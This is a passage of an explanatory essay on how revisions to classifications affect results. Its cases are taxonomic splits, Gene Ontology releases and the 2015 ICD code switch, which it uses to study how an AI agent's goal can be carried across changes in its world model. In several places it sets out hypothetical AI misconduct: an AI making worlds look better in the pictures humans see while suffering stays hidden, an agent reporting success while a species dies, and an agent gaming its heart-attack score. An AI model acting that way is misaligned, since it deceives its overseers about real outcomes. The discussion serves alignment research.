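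Defenders of consensus ontologies can reply that this takes too much work. Barry Smith warned in 2009 that combining biological data would become "even more intractable" if each research group used its own classification. Eleven classifications form 55 pairs, of which Franz and colleagues compared 12. A program can derive some of the other comparisons, but not all. For example, if group A overlaps B and B overlaps C, any of the five relations could hold between A and C. Sterner and colleagues concede that translation is labour-intensive and that a single classification takes less work wherever everyone can accept it.

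They answer that consensus only postpones the work, because accepted views change and somebody must then translate the old records. SNOMED CT's links from retired terms to current ones are evidence of this. But people who use the same release of a shared vocabulary don't have to translate each other's new records, which saves a health service a lot of work. Franz and Thau suggest that agreement is easier to reach when people can choose a classification for its usefulness, as they can with pizzas or diseases. Taxonomists, however, want to reconstruct the one family tree that evolution produced, and they can't settle its shape by convention.

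### The pointers problem

The designers of an agent might also try to tie its goal to things in the world instead of a definition. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why this is difficult. He imagines an AI that learns what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, he will rank that world the same as an otherwise similar one without the genocide, although he would much prefer the second.

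Let *x* be the true state of a world and *o* the pictures a person sees of it. The person cares about U(*x*), the value of the true state, but can report only E[U(*x*) | *o*], an estimate based on the pictures. An AI that learns to maximise the reported estimate can raise it by improving the world or by choosing pictures that make the world look better. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* describes the likely result as an AI that treats suffering as acceptable if no human can see it.

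Telling the AI to maximise U(*x*) instead isn't enough, because *x* belongs to the person's own model of the world. People infer happiness, for example, from faces and behaviour. An entry on the forum LessWrong, also called *The Pointers Problem*, describes the task as finding a function that maps a thing in the model, such as a chair, to the corresponding thing in reality. Wentworth allows that nothing in the world, or in the AI's model of it, may correspond to the thing in the person's model. Unlike the single agent in de Blanc's paper, the person and the AI have different models from the start.

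A type specimen solves part of this problem. Hackel and Weakley disagreed about *A. virginicus*, but they could have examined the same dried plant, which doesn't depend on either man's ideas about grasses. Designers could point to a diamond in the same way. They can't keep happiness as a specimen, but they can point to happy people.

Stuart Armstrong hopes that examples would be enough to specify some goals. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he discusses an AI that has learned its goal from videos of happy people. The goal that best fits its training is to produce such videos. But an AI with a good model of the world would also have a concept of the people in them, and that concept explains the examples far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter would. If designers could rule out producing videos as the goal, the next-best interpretation might be close to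 what they wanted. Armstrong calls this a strong belief that he has not proved.

### Concept extrapolation

Franklin and colleagues illustrate concept extrapolation, Armstrong's term for extending a concept beyond its original examples, with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because permanent unconsciousness and the decay of the brain always went with it. Surgeons later learned to stop a patient's heart and transplant another, so a police AI using the old definition would arrest them for multiple killings. The old records of deaths fit both that definition and the newer one, brain death, just as Homer's examples of honour fit more than one reading.

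CoinRun, a simple video game, has the same structure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that were rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agents tended to run past it to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in every training level.

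Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to correct this without giving the agent any rewards in the new levels. Their agent first learned which situations earned a reward in the original levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. A program called ACE compared the old and new images and produced two candidate goals that both fitted the old rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at a typical image for each and chose the coin. The agent then trained on that goal. The experimenters tested each agent on 50,000 new levels, with these results:

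| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. Compared with that rate, ordinary training added less than four percentage points, and ACE with a human choice added about 16. The experimenters also saw their agent turn back for a coin that the ordinary agent ignored. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the scores don't separate the levels where it pursued the wrong goal from those where it got stuck or ran into a monster.

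*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of the method on images and text. This version trains two classifiers to agree on the labelled examples and to disagree confidently about some of the new, unlabelled ones. One test uses pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, usually against a matching background of water or land. An ordinary classifier trained to identify the birds got 84.7% of them right. One ACE classifier got 92.8% of the birds right, and the other got 90.7% of the backgrounds right, though nobody had labelled the backgrounds.

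These figures show that the intended concept was among the candidates, but not that the program could identify it, because the experimenters used the test's correct answers to match each classifier to a concept. The method also needs a rough minimum for how often the concepts disagree in the new data, and it performs poorly if that minimum is set too high. Daniels and colleagues warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about features unrelated to the intended concept. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that earlier methods of this kind were also highly sensitive to the data they received.

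This dependence is partly unavoidable. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes images that show either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each digit would also distinguish the two kinds of image. New images with a zero above a one show that the upper and lower digits can differ. Images that combine half of one digit with half of another would suggest different features. An agent therefore learns which parts of a concept can vary separately only from cases in which they do, or from a world model that predicts such cases.

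### One member but no boundary

A type specimen belongs to its species on any correct use of the species' name, but it doesn't show which other organisms belong. Franz and colleagues make this objection to relying on types alone. It is more serious for an agent, because taxonomists can use a name for decades while they argue about its boundary, but an agent acting on a goal has to decide which things count. If it is looking for the easiest way to succeed, it may well choose something near the boundary. If it were told to grow as much *A. virginicus* as possible, for example, it would have a reason to plant whichever doubtful variety grew fastest.

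The *A. capillipes* split shows how a goal can lose part of its content while its name stays correct. Suppose a conservation agency told an agent in 2014 to save *A. capillipes* from extinction. The name then covered both the dryland and the wetland plants. If the agent follows the type, then after Weakley's split it only has to protect the plants that kept the name. It could let every *A. dealbatus* die and still report success. If the agency had specified "*A. capillipes* according to the 2014 classification", the agent would protect both.

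An agency that wants to save a natural species, whatever its limits prove to be, should use the type and let later research correct the boundary. The concept label is better for saving all the plants growing under that name at the time, but it can preserve a mistake, and it doesn't settle how to treat a new hybrid that the classification's author never considered.

More examples can mark more of the boundary. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere. Those examples worked because they separated the coin from the end of the level, as the test did. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to identify in advance which levels separate the true goal from a substitute. But it assumes that the agent can train on those levels and that the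 reward there is reliable, so somebody must already know the right answer in the borderline cases, and nobody knew it for carbon-14.

Armstrong and colleagues asked a person about each new case, so they didn't have to foresee every case. In CoinRun, a single choice was enough because there were only two candidates and the images made the difference obvious. Wentworth's AI would learn nothing from asking the same kind of question about its two worlds, because the pictures of them look alike.

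## How much does a revision change the results that depend on the terms?

Even if curators carry over every old record correctly, a revision can change the results that people calculate from those records. Researchers have measured this for the Gene Ontology by repeating old analyses on different releases. They have also measured it for American health records, because the whole country replaced its diagnostic codes on a single day in 2015.

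### The same gene lists on different releases

Suppose an analyst uses enrichment analysis to look for unusually common terms among 500 genes that are more active in a disease. If 200 of 20,000 human genes, or 1%, are annotated with "immune response", a random list of 500 genes would contain about five of them. If the analyst's list contains 20, the term counts as enriched. Software repeats the test for thousands of terms and tightens the threshold to limit false positives.

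The release affects this calculation because the ontology must contain the term, curators must have annotated enough genes to it, and the relations between terms determine which genes also count towards broader terms.

*Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) repeated the enrichment analysis of gene lists from 104 analyses of 92 diseases, using Gene Ontology releases from each year between 2004 and 2015. The lists stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the Gene Ontology. The paper compared each set of enriched terms with the set from March 2015 using the Jaccard index, which is the number of terms in both sets divided by the number in either. A score of 1 means identical results and 0 means no overlap.

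The study also varied the ontology and the annotations separately. With the 2004 ontology and the 2015 annotations, the median score was 0.27. With the 2015 ontology and older annotations, the median exceeded 0.1 only with annotations from after 2010. New annotations therefore changed the results more than new terms and relations did. For an agent, new annotations correspond to learning more facts, and new terms and relations correspond to revising the concepts that express those facts.

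The influenza list shows both effects. It gave four enriched terms in 2004, none about immunity, and 112 in 2015. Even if all four were among the 112, the score could be no higher than 4/112, or about 0.04. One term missing in 2004 was "response to interferon-gamma", a part of the body's defence against the virus that researchers had known about since 1981. Curators added the term in 2008, but until 2011 only 15 genes were annotated to it, and only two of those were among the 967 genes in the list. By 2012, 87 genes were annotated to it, and the term became enriched. Tomczak and colleagues attribute the rise to the 2009 influenza pandemic, after which researchers published far more on the disease. The result therefore depended partly on how much researchers had published about influenza.

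Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018), in *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology and their impact on genomic data*, ran a larger test. They analysed 2,573 published gene lists twice, once with the release closest to the date of publication and once with that of January 2018. The average number of enriched terms rose from 21 to 110. Such growth lowers the Jaccard index even when all the old terms are still enriched, so they needed a fairer standard. They paired the old result for one list with the new result for an unrelated list, many times over, and called a list stable if its own two results were more similar than 95% of these random pairs. By this standard, 53% of the lists were stable:

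| Time since publication | Share of lists that were stable |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 71% |
| 10 to 12 years | 55% |
| 12 to 16 years | 38% |

The standard for stability is low. A result only has to resemble its earlier version more than it resembles an unrelated experiment, so a Jaccard index of 0.01 could be enough. Jacobson and colleagues also found no reliable way to predict which lists would be stable.

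Some earlier studies were more reassuring. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 study by Groß and colleagues that found stable results once similar terms counted as matches. Tomczak and colleagues reply that this study used only two datasets and compared releases at most four years apart, while small yearly changes add up over a decade. Both findings can be right, because an analysis's results may change little over a few years but a lot over 15.

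A new result can be better even when the score is low. For influenza it was plainly better, because it included a response that biologists already knew about. In a 2013 study also included in the review, Clarke and colleagues found that the Gene Ontology's performance on test datasets improved over time, although they examined only the parts relevant to those datasets.

Laboratories can also disagree because they use different releases at the same time. *Benchmarking multiple gene ontology enrichment tools* reports that tools based on the same method can give substantially different results, partly because they contain different versions of the ontology and annotations. *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* warns that the tools follow different update schedules. Users may therefore not notice that the versions differ. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment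 analysis* (Mubeen, Kodamullil and colleagues, 2022) reports that Wadi and colleagues examined published studies in 2016 and found that most had used outdated definitions of biological pathways. The number of pathways and processes in major databases had doubled in the previous seven years.

### Small revisions with wide effects

One edit can affect thousands of annotations. *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* (Huntley, Sawford and colleagues, 2014) describes a change to GO:0003700, the term for transcription factor activity. The term was linked to the process "transcription, DNA-dependent", so software inferred that every protein with the activity, including p53, took part in that process. In November 2011 the curators decided that this wasn't always true and removed the link. About 2,500 annotations to the process disappeared, though nobody had retired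 either term or found fault with an experiment.

Other losses come from database maintenance rather than biology. In the same month, the rat genome database updated the file that matches its identifiers to those of a protein database, and about 20,000 annotations of rat proteins dropped out of the release. In 2013 a plant database paused its automatic annotation of some species, which removed about 125,000 annotations for three months. A researcher comparing releases from before and after such a loss might mistake it for a change in scientific opinion.

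Pernisch, Dell'Aglio and Bernstein (2021), in *Beware of the hierarchy*, studied which kinds of revision most change the statements that a reasoner can infer from an ontology. They compared 1,090 pairs of successive versions of nine biomedical ontologies, including the Gene Ontology. Changes to the hierarchy of subtypes caused most of the changes in inferred statements, and most other edits made little difference. No type of edit, such as adding or moving a term, consistently had a large effect across the ontologies, so the location of an edit was a better guide to its effect than its type.

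The nine ontologies consist mainly of hierarchies, so the finding may not hold for a world model with many causal or spatial relations. Counting inferred statements also gives each one equal weight. Losing one could matter more to a particular goal than losing a thousand others, and an agent's designers would have to recalculate the goal itself to find out.

### The American change of codes in 2015

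On 1 October 2015, American hospitals and doctors switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM diagnostic codes. Both are American versions of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. Insurers use the codes to decide payments, and health officials use them to count diseases.

*Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) reports 14,567 codes before the change from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM and 71,486 in 2017. Much of the growth was in injuries, where about 2,600 diagnosis codes became 43,000, according to *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends*. Only 5% of the old codes correspond one to one to a new code. The federal government's official maps, the General Equivalence Mappings, therefore mark many matches as approximate and some old codes as equivalent only to a combination of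 new ones. Each direction has its own map, and translating a code forwards and then back may not produce the original code.

Ellis and colleagues measured the effect in insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, which covered at least 18 million people in any month. In October 2015, the month of the switch, 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes. Analysts rarely count single codes, so the researchers grouped them using three existing systems. None of the World Health Organization's 19 chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, rose or fell by 20% or more at the switch. But 20 of the 127 groups in a federal system for adjusting payments to insurers did, and so did 46 of the 282 groups in a system often used for research.

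The table shows some of the largest changes in the payment system. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Group | People per 10,000 in September 2015 | Immediate change | Change per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.88 | +131.5% | +1.2 |
| Unstable angina and similar conditions | 2.85 | −31.6% | −0.9 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 27.52 | +92.4% | +25.4 |
| Diabetes without complications | 116.77 | −19.1% | −22.3 |
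| Completed pregnancy with complications | 5.17 | −54.5% | −2.8 |

Most of the rise in complicated diabetes matches a fall in uncomplicated diabetes, which suggests that patients were reclassified rather than getting sicker. Ellis and colleagues found the reason in the codes. Under ICD-9-CM, a doctor might record diabetes and low blood sugar separately, and the grouping software wouldn't necessarily connect them. ICD-10-CM has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar, and the software counts it as complicated diabetes.

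The payment system's count of heart attacks more than doubled because it began to include non-STEMI heart attacks, which lack a characteristic pattern on a heart tracing. The research system, which drew on the same patients and claims, already included them, and its count hardly changed. Most of the missing pregnancy complications don't reappear in the payment system's other pregnancy groups. Someone who looked only at that system might have concluded that childbirth had suddenly become much safer.

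### Separating a change in coding from a change in the world

Analysts who have only the coded totals can look for a break at the date of the changeover. For each group, Ellis and colleagues fitted an equation that, leaving out the seasons, has this form:

y = a + bt + cD + dD(t − t₀)

Here y is the share of people with the diagnosis in month t, t₀ is the month of the changeover, and D is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The number b is the trend before the changeover, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in the trend. A large c suggests a change in coding, because the share of people who have a disease rarely jumps across a whole country on the day a new rule takes effect. The study also found that the population's mix of ages, sexes and insurance plans had stayed nearly constant.

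A change in the trend is harder to interpret. Over the 26 months after the changeover, diabetes with chronic complications rose a further 24% relative to its earlier trend. The equation can't show whether doctors were getting used to the new codes or patients were getting sicker. Some effects of learning the codes are brief. *Interrupted time series design* examined records of hospital stays for injuries in Kentucky, and the share that gave a cause dropped in October 2015 and recovered in November. Other researchers avoid the break. *Opioid-Related Hospitalization and Its Association With Chronic Diseases* covers 2011 to 2015 but leaves out the last three months, so it can't show what happened to opioid-related stays after the change.

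A more direct way to measure a revision's effect is to have trained coders assign both old and new codes to the same original records. Dividing the number of cases under the new system by the number under the old gives a comparability ratio. The United States had moved its death statistics to ICD-10 earlier, in 1999, and the National Center for Health Statistics prepared by coding deaths from 1996 under both systems. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was about 0.70, so the change in coding alone would reduce recorded deaths from them by about 30%. For Alzheimer's disease it was about 1.55. Analysts can multiply the old totals by these ratios before comparing them with the new ones.

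A comparability ratio corrects totals, not individual records, so it can't show which of the old pneumonia deaths would now be assigned another cause. It is also based on the mix of cases at the time of the double coding, so it becomes less accurate if that mix changes. The method works only if someone has kept the death certificates or patients' notes.

Biologists can do the equivalent of double coding by computer because the Gene Ontology archives its releases. They need only the original gene list and the name of the release. Tomczak and colleagues recommend publishing both, and Aleksander and colleagues ask every user to cite the release.

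### When an agent's score changes

An agent that revises its concepts can misread its own progress in the same way. Suppose a city asks an agent to reduce heart attacks. In the first year, its concept of a heart attack covers only STEMI, the type with the characteristic heart tracing. At the start of the second year, it learns about non-STEMI heart attacks and widens the concept to include them. The numbers below are invented.

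| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| STEMI | 400 | 300 |
| Non-STEMI | 600 | 700 |
| Heart attacks, old concept | 400 | 300 |
| Heart attacks, new concept | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the agent compares its original score for the first year with its new score for the second, heart attacks seem to have risen from 400 to 1,000. It might abandon a programme that was preventing STEMI. To avoid this mistake, it can score both years under both concepts. Let N be the count under the new concept and O the count under the old one, with the year in brackets. Then:

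N(2) − O(1) = [N(2) − N(1)] + [N(1) − O(1)] = 0 + 600

The first bracket is the change in the world, and the second is the effect of the new concept on the same year. The whole apparent increase comes from the new concept.

The agent could just as well measure the change in the world with the old concept, as O(2) − O(1), which is −100. So double scoring removes the false alarm but gives two results for the agent's progress, a 25% improvement under the old concept and no improvement under the new one. The city would have to say which measure it cares about. If it wants fewer heart attacks of any kind, the programme achieved nothing overall, and the old score left out the rise in non-STEMI.

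A revision that raises the score may do more harm than one that lowers it, because people are less likely to investigate an improvement. If the agent's task were to make childbirth safer, a change like the one in the payment system would cut its count of complicated pregnancies by more than half overnight. The designers could guard against this by keeping a fixed set of past situations and rescoring them whenever the agent revises a concept. Past situations can't change, so any change in their score must come from the revision.

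To do this, the agent would need to store its original observations, such as the heart tracings. A log that contained only "400 heart attacks" would be as little use as a hospital's old codes without the notes. The stored situations must also include cases that the two concepts treat differently, because a set that contained only STEMI cases would give the same score before and after the revision.

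New knowledge can change the score even if the concepts stay the same. An agent that tests more patients will find more heart attacks, just as research on influenza produced more annotations. The designers could separate the two effects, as Tomczak and colleagues did, by first changing only the agent's concepts and then changing only its information.

### Staying with an old release

An agent could avoid these problems by never revising the concepts in its goal. Jacobson and colleagues give reasons to consider this for the Gene Ontology. Its annotations sometimes change back and forth within months, which suggests that not every change is an improvement. In 2007 and 2008, an automatic annotation linking the heart-muscle gene ACTC1 to apoptosis, a form of cell death, repeatedly appeared and disappeared. Newer releases also produce ever longer lists of enriched terms, and it isn't clear that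 the extra terms are useful. Some analysts might be better served by an earlier, simpler release.

But an analyst who had stayed with the 2004 release would still have found nothing about immunity in the influenza genes. *Representing Kidney Development Using the Gene Ontology* reports a similar effect. After a project added terms and annotations for the kidney, the same kidney gene lists produced significantly more enriched terms, most of which had not been enriched before. Analysts can also shorten the results from a current release. Aleksander and colleagues report that analysts who use only a reviewed set of human annotations get far fewer enriched terms and still find the relevant ones.

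Many biologists have used old annotations without choosing to. DAVID, a popular enrichment website, went nearly seven years without updating its annotations, and Jacobson and colleagues were struck by how little its users complained. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026) points out that a later version of DAVID, used for more than 10,000 publications, has been offline since 2022, so nobody can rerun those analyses exactly.

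The problems a revision causes an agent depend on how much of the old model it keeps. If it keeps the whole model, its predictions get no better, and it may misinterpret new evidence as badly as Arbital's AIXI-atomic, which could explain quantum physics only as a simulation. If it keeps the old concepts for its goal but uses a new model for its predictions, it has to translate every predicted outcome back into the old concepts. A hospital that kept counting diseases by ICD-9-CM would likewise have to translate each new record. Translating detailed codes into general ones is often easy, as in a merge, but the official maps show that it isn't always exact. Each later revision would add another step to the translation.

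The goal would also keep the limits of the old concepts. The city's agent would ignore non-STEMI heart attacks for as long as it ran, even if its new model predicted them perfectly. It might choose a treatment that turned STEMIs into non-STEMIs, because that would improve its score.

Keeping a release for a limited time has fewer drawbacks than keeping it indefinitely. A laboratory can finish a study on one release and then repeat the analysis on the next. An agent could keep its concepts fixed during a task and revise them at set dates, scoring its results under both the old and new concepts each time. Frequent revisions would make it easier to trace a change in the score to its cause. But as the Gene Ontology's yearly changes show, small differences can accumulate, so the agent should also compare each new score with the score under its original concepts.

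## Can the translation of a goal be calculated?

Curators rely on judgement when they translate old terms into new ones. De Blanc proposed that an agent could instead calculate the translation of its goal by comparing its old and new world models. Later theorists have worked out when an exact translation must exist.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc works with finite state models. The world is always in one of a fixed number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state, and the agent's sensors give a reading. For each action x, a table Tˣ holds the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, holds the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has the same actions and sensors in the old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁.

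The translation map φ assigns each new state to one or more old states, with a probability for each. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state s is

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U(r)

where the sum runs over all old states r. The agent values a new state at the average utility of the old states that correspond to it.

This map runs from new to old, whereas a hospital converts its records from old codes to new ones, so different revisions are easy for each. When SNOMED CT's curators replaced "Unilateral mastalgia" with terms for left and right breast pain, no program could sort the old records between the two terms. An agent with the goal of reducing pain in one breast would have no trouble with this split, because pain on either side counts. A merge is harder for the agent. If its goal concerned only the left breast and its new model had a single concept for both sides, the new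 states would not specify which breast was in pain.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should pair the corresponding states, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should approximately pair them. He expects good models to resemble each other because they describe the same reality.

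To measure the resemblance, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, although it may not be a true inverse. The two maps let each model simulate the other. The agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also predict similar sensor readings.

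De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log[P(i)/Q(i)]. It is zero when the distribution Q matches P and grows as Q becomes a worse approximation. For a table, he adds up the divergences of its columns. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are those that minimise this total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sums over x compare predictions about actions, and the other two terms compare predictions about sensor readings. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, a slip that his description in words corrects.)

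### A corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The agent then learns that the corridor has five places.

His program started with random maps and adjusted them as long as the total fell. This procedure can get stuck at a map that no small change improves, and different runs ended at different maps. He ran it ten times and kept the best result. Each column below shows how φ translates one new place.

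| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the new middle place corresponds almost equally to the two old inner places. The old goal then gives a utility of 1 to the new right end and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would expect.

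De Blanc's figures also show how much the translation loses. Suppose the agent is in the middle of the new corridor and steps right. The new model predicts that it will reach place 4. Predicting through the old model gives a probability of only 0.36 for place 4, with 0.50 for the right end and 0.14 for staying in the middle. The divergence for this column is log(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits. No pair of maps could reduce the total to zero, because a model with four places can't represent five separately.

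He observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. That is a fair description of the old corridor, where each inner place comes back as itself about 85% of the time. But the middle of the new corridor comes back as itself only 28% of the time, and usually as one of its neighbours.

### A goal in the middle of the corridor

The right end is an easy target because the agent's sensors identify it. De Blanc doesn't discuss a goal set on one of the inner places, but his map supplies the result. Suppose the designers had given a utility of 1 to the second place in the old corridor. The second row of the map then gives the five new places utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. Whether this is right depends on why the designers chose the second place:

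| What the designers wanted | Where it is in the new corridor | Utility under the map |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the left end | Place 2 | 1 |
| Two steps from the right end | Place 3 | 0.503 |
| The place with the charging socket | Wherever the socket is | 0, 0.503 or 1 |

All three descriptions fitted the same place in the old corridor. In the new corridor, the agent goes to place 2 whichever description the designers had in mind. The utility of 1 reflects only how well the two places match in structure, even though it looks like certainty.

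The value of 0.503 can also lead the agent to make a bad choice. Suppose it can either reach the middle for certain or take a risky route that leads to place 2 with a probability of 0.45 and otherwise to the left end. It will choose the middle, because 0.503 is more than 0.45. If the designers wanted it at place 2, one step from the left end, it is then certain to fail, although the risky route had a 45% chance of success.

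The map contains the probability that a new place corresponds to each old one, which is different from the probability that the designers wanted the new place. If the designers meant exactly one of the five places, the probabilities that they meant each one would add up to 1, but the utilities add up to 1.503. This rules out defending the gamble as rational by reading 0.503 as the probability that the designers meant the middle.

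### What the method ignores

De Blanc deliberately leaves out the names of states. This makes sense for a model that an agent has learned by itself, whose states may have no readable names. But names can contain information that the structure lacks. For example, a delivery robot might move between a ward and a storeroom through a single door. Its sensors give the same reading in both rooms, so it keeps track of where it is by counting its moves. If it switches to a new model that also has two rooms, de Blanc's total is zero both for the correct map and for one that swaps the rooms. With the wrong map, a robot that should wait in the ward will wait in the storeroom. A shared label or identifier would show which map is correct.

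The method also leaves the utility function out of the total, so the agent uses the same map for every goal and gives errors equal weight whether or not they affect the goal. A map that matches a thousand irrelevant states well could have a low total even if it matches the one state in the goal badly.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves several extensions open, including one to models with continuous quantities, which his own temperature example would need. He hoped that programmers could eventually write a utility function for one model they understood and have a program translate it into all the agent's other possible models before switching the agent on. Such a program would have given Arbital's diamond maximiser a way to value universes made of quarks.

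### Concepts that another model must contain

De Blanc's program always returns a map, even when no good translation exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead look for concepts that an agent can be sure of finding in another model. They study latent variables, the unobserved quantities in a model that explain what an agent observes.

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the same environment. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what they observe, such as the gas at opposite ends of a sealed box, and let Λ_A and Λ_B be their latent variables. The theorem has three conditions:

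- **Agreement.** Both models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each latent variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once Alice knows Λ_A, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂, and the same is true of Bob and Λ_B.
- **Redundancy.** Alice could work out Λ_A from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy, such as the temperature of a box of gas in equilibrium. Temperature satisfies redundancy because a measurement at either end of the box gives the same value. It satisfies mediation because, once Alice knows it, she can learn practically nothing about the molecules' motion at one end from their exact motion at the other.

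By the theorem, if Λ_A is a natural latent, it must be a function of Λ_B, whatever concepts Bob uses. For any fixed value of Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But by redundancy they are always equal. Two quantities can be independent and always equal only if they are constant. Each value of Λ_B therefore allows just one value of Λ_A.

Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent variable, since once he knows X₁ he can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice can therefore be sure that her concept is a function of his only if it can be computed from X₁ alone. The same argument applies to X₂.

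An agent could use this result to carry a goal over to a new model. If its utility depends only on Λ_A, and Λ_A = g(Λ_B), then the utility in the new model is U(g(Λ_B)). This has the same form as de Blanc's translation, but with no probabilities to average over. The result also gives a reason to expect that an agent with the goal of keeping a gas at 293 kelvins could find temperature in a quantum model, because any model that explains why the two ends of the box are related has to contain enough information to determine the temperature. But the theorem doesn't give a method for finding g. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

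### Approximate concepts and missing ones

Real concepts seldom satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, the new latent variable determines the old one to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most were heads. She then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The tosses are independent once the bias is known, so mediation holds exactly. The theorem therefore guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Almost all the uncertainty comes from coins close to fair.

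The bound is reassuring for someone who wants to predict a typical case, but less so for someone who has given an agent a goal, because it is an average. An average of 0.12 bits could mean that the old concept's value is certain in 88% of cases and equally likely to be either of two values in the other 12%. An agent chooses which situations to bring about, so it may end up in the uncertain cases far more than 12% of the time.

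Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observation alone and the two are independent once that quantity is known. The heights of fathers and their adult sons are correlated but don't meet this condition, because a father's height doesn't determine any non-trivial fact that his son's height also determines. Geneticists can still explain the correlation by shared genes, and "genes for height" is a good concept, but it lacks this guarantee because nobody can determine the genes from either man's height.

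People also care about things that leave few traces. The remote genocide in Wentworth's earlier example fails the redundancy condition because at most one of the pictures would reveal it. An agent that sees only the pictures may have a concept of genocide, and its next model may too, but this theorem doesn't ensure it.

### When the old model was wrong

Agents usually revise their models because the old ones made bad predictions, so the agreement condition may not hold. In de Blanc's corridor, getting from one end to the other takes three steps to the right in the old model and four in the new one. The theorem doesn't apply here, but his method can handle the disagreement because it only tries to make the difference small.

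Wentworth and Lorell argue that the models need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. An old theory can be wrong about much else, but if it correctly predicted two parts of the world, its natural latents over those parts will be functions of the concepts in any later theory that explains how the parts are related. They suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts are likely to survive.

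Mass illustrates both the use and the limits of the check. Newton's physics and relativity make almost the same predictions about a slowly moving ball. Two careful weighings would each reveal its mass, and their small errors are independent once the mass is known. Relativity should therefore contain something that determines the ball's Newtonian mass. It contains two such quantities, rest mass and relativistic mass, which are practically equal at low speeds. If an agent's goal is to keep the mass of some slow particles constant, either will do. At high speeds the two differ, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one. As with Homer's "honour", several translations fit all the old cases but give different answers in the new ones.

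Even for the slow ball, the two theories' predictions differ very slightly. Wentworth and Lorell's bounds allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in agreement. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post from the same research programme, gives a counterexample that shows why this limitation matters.

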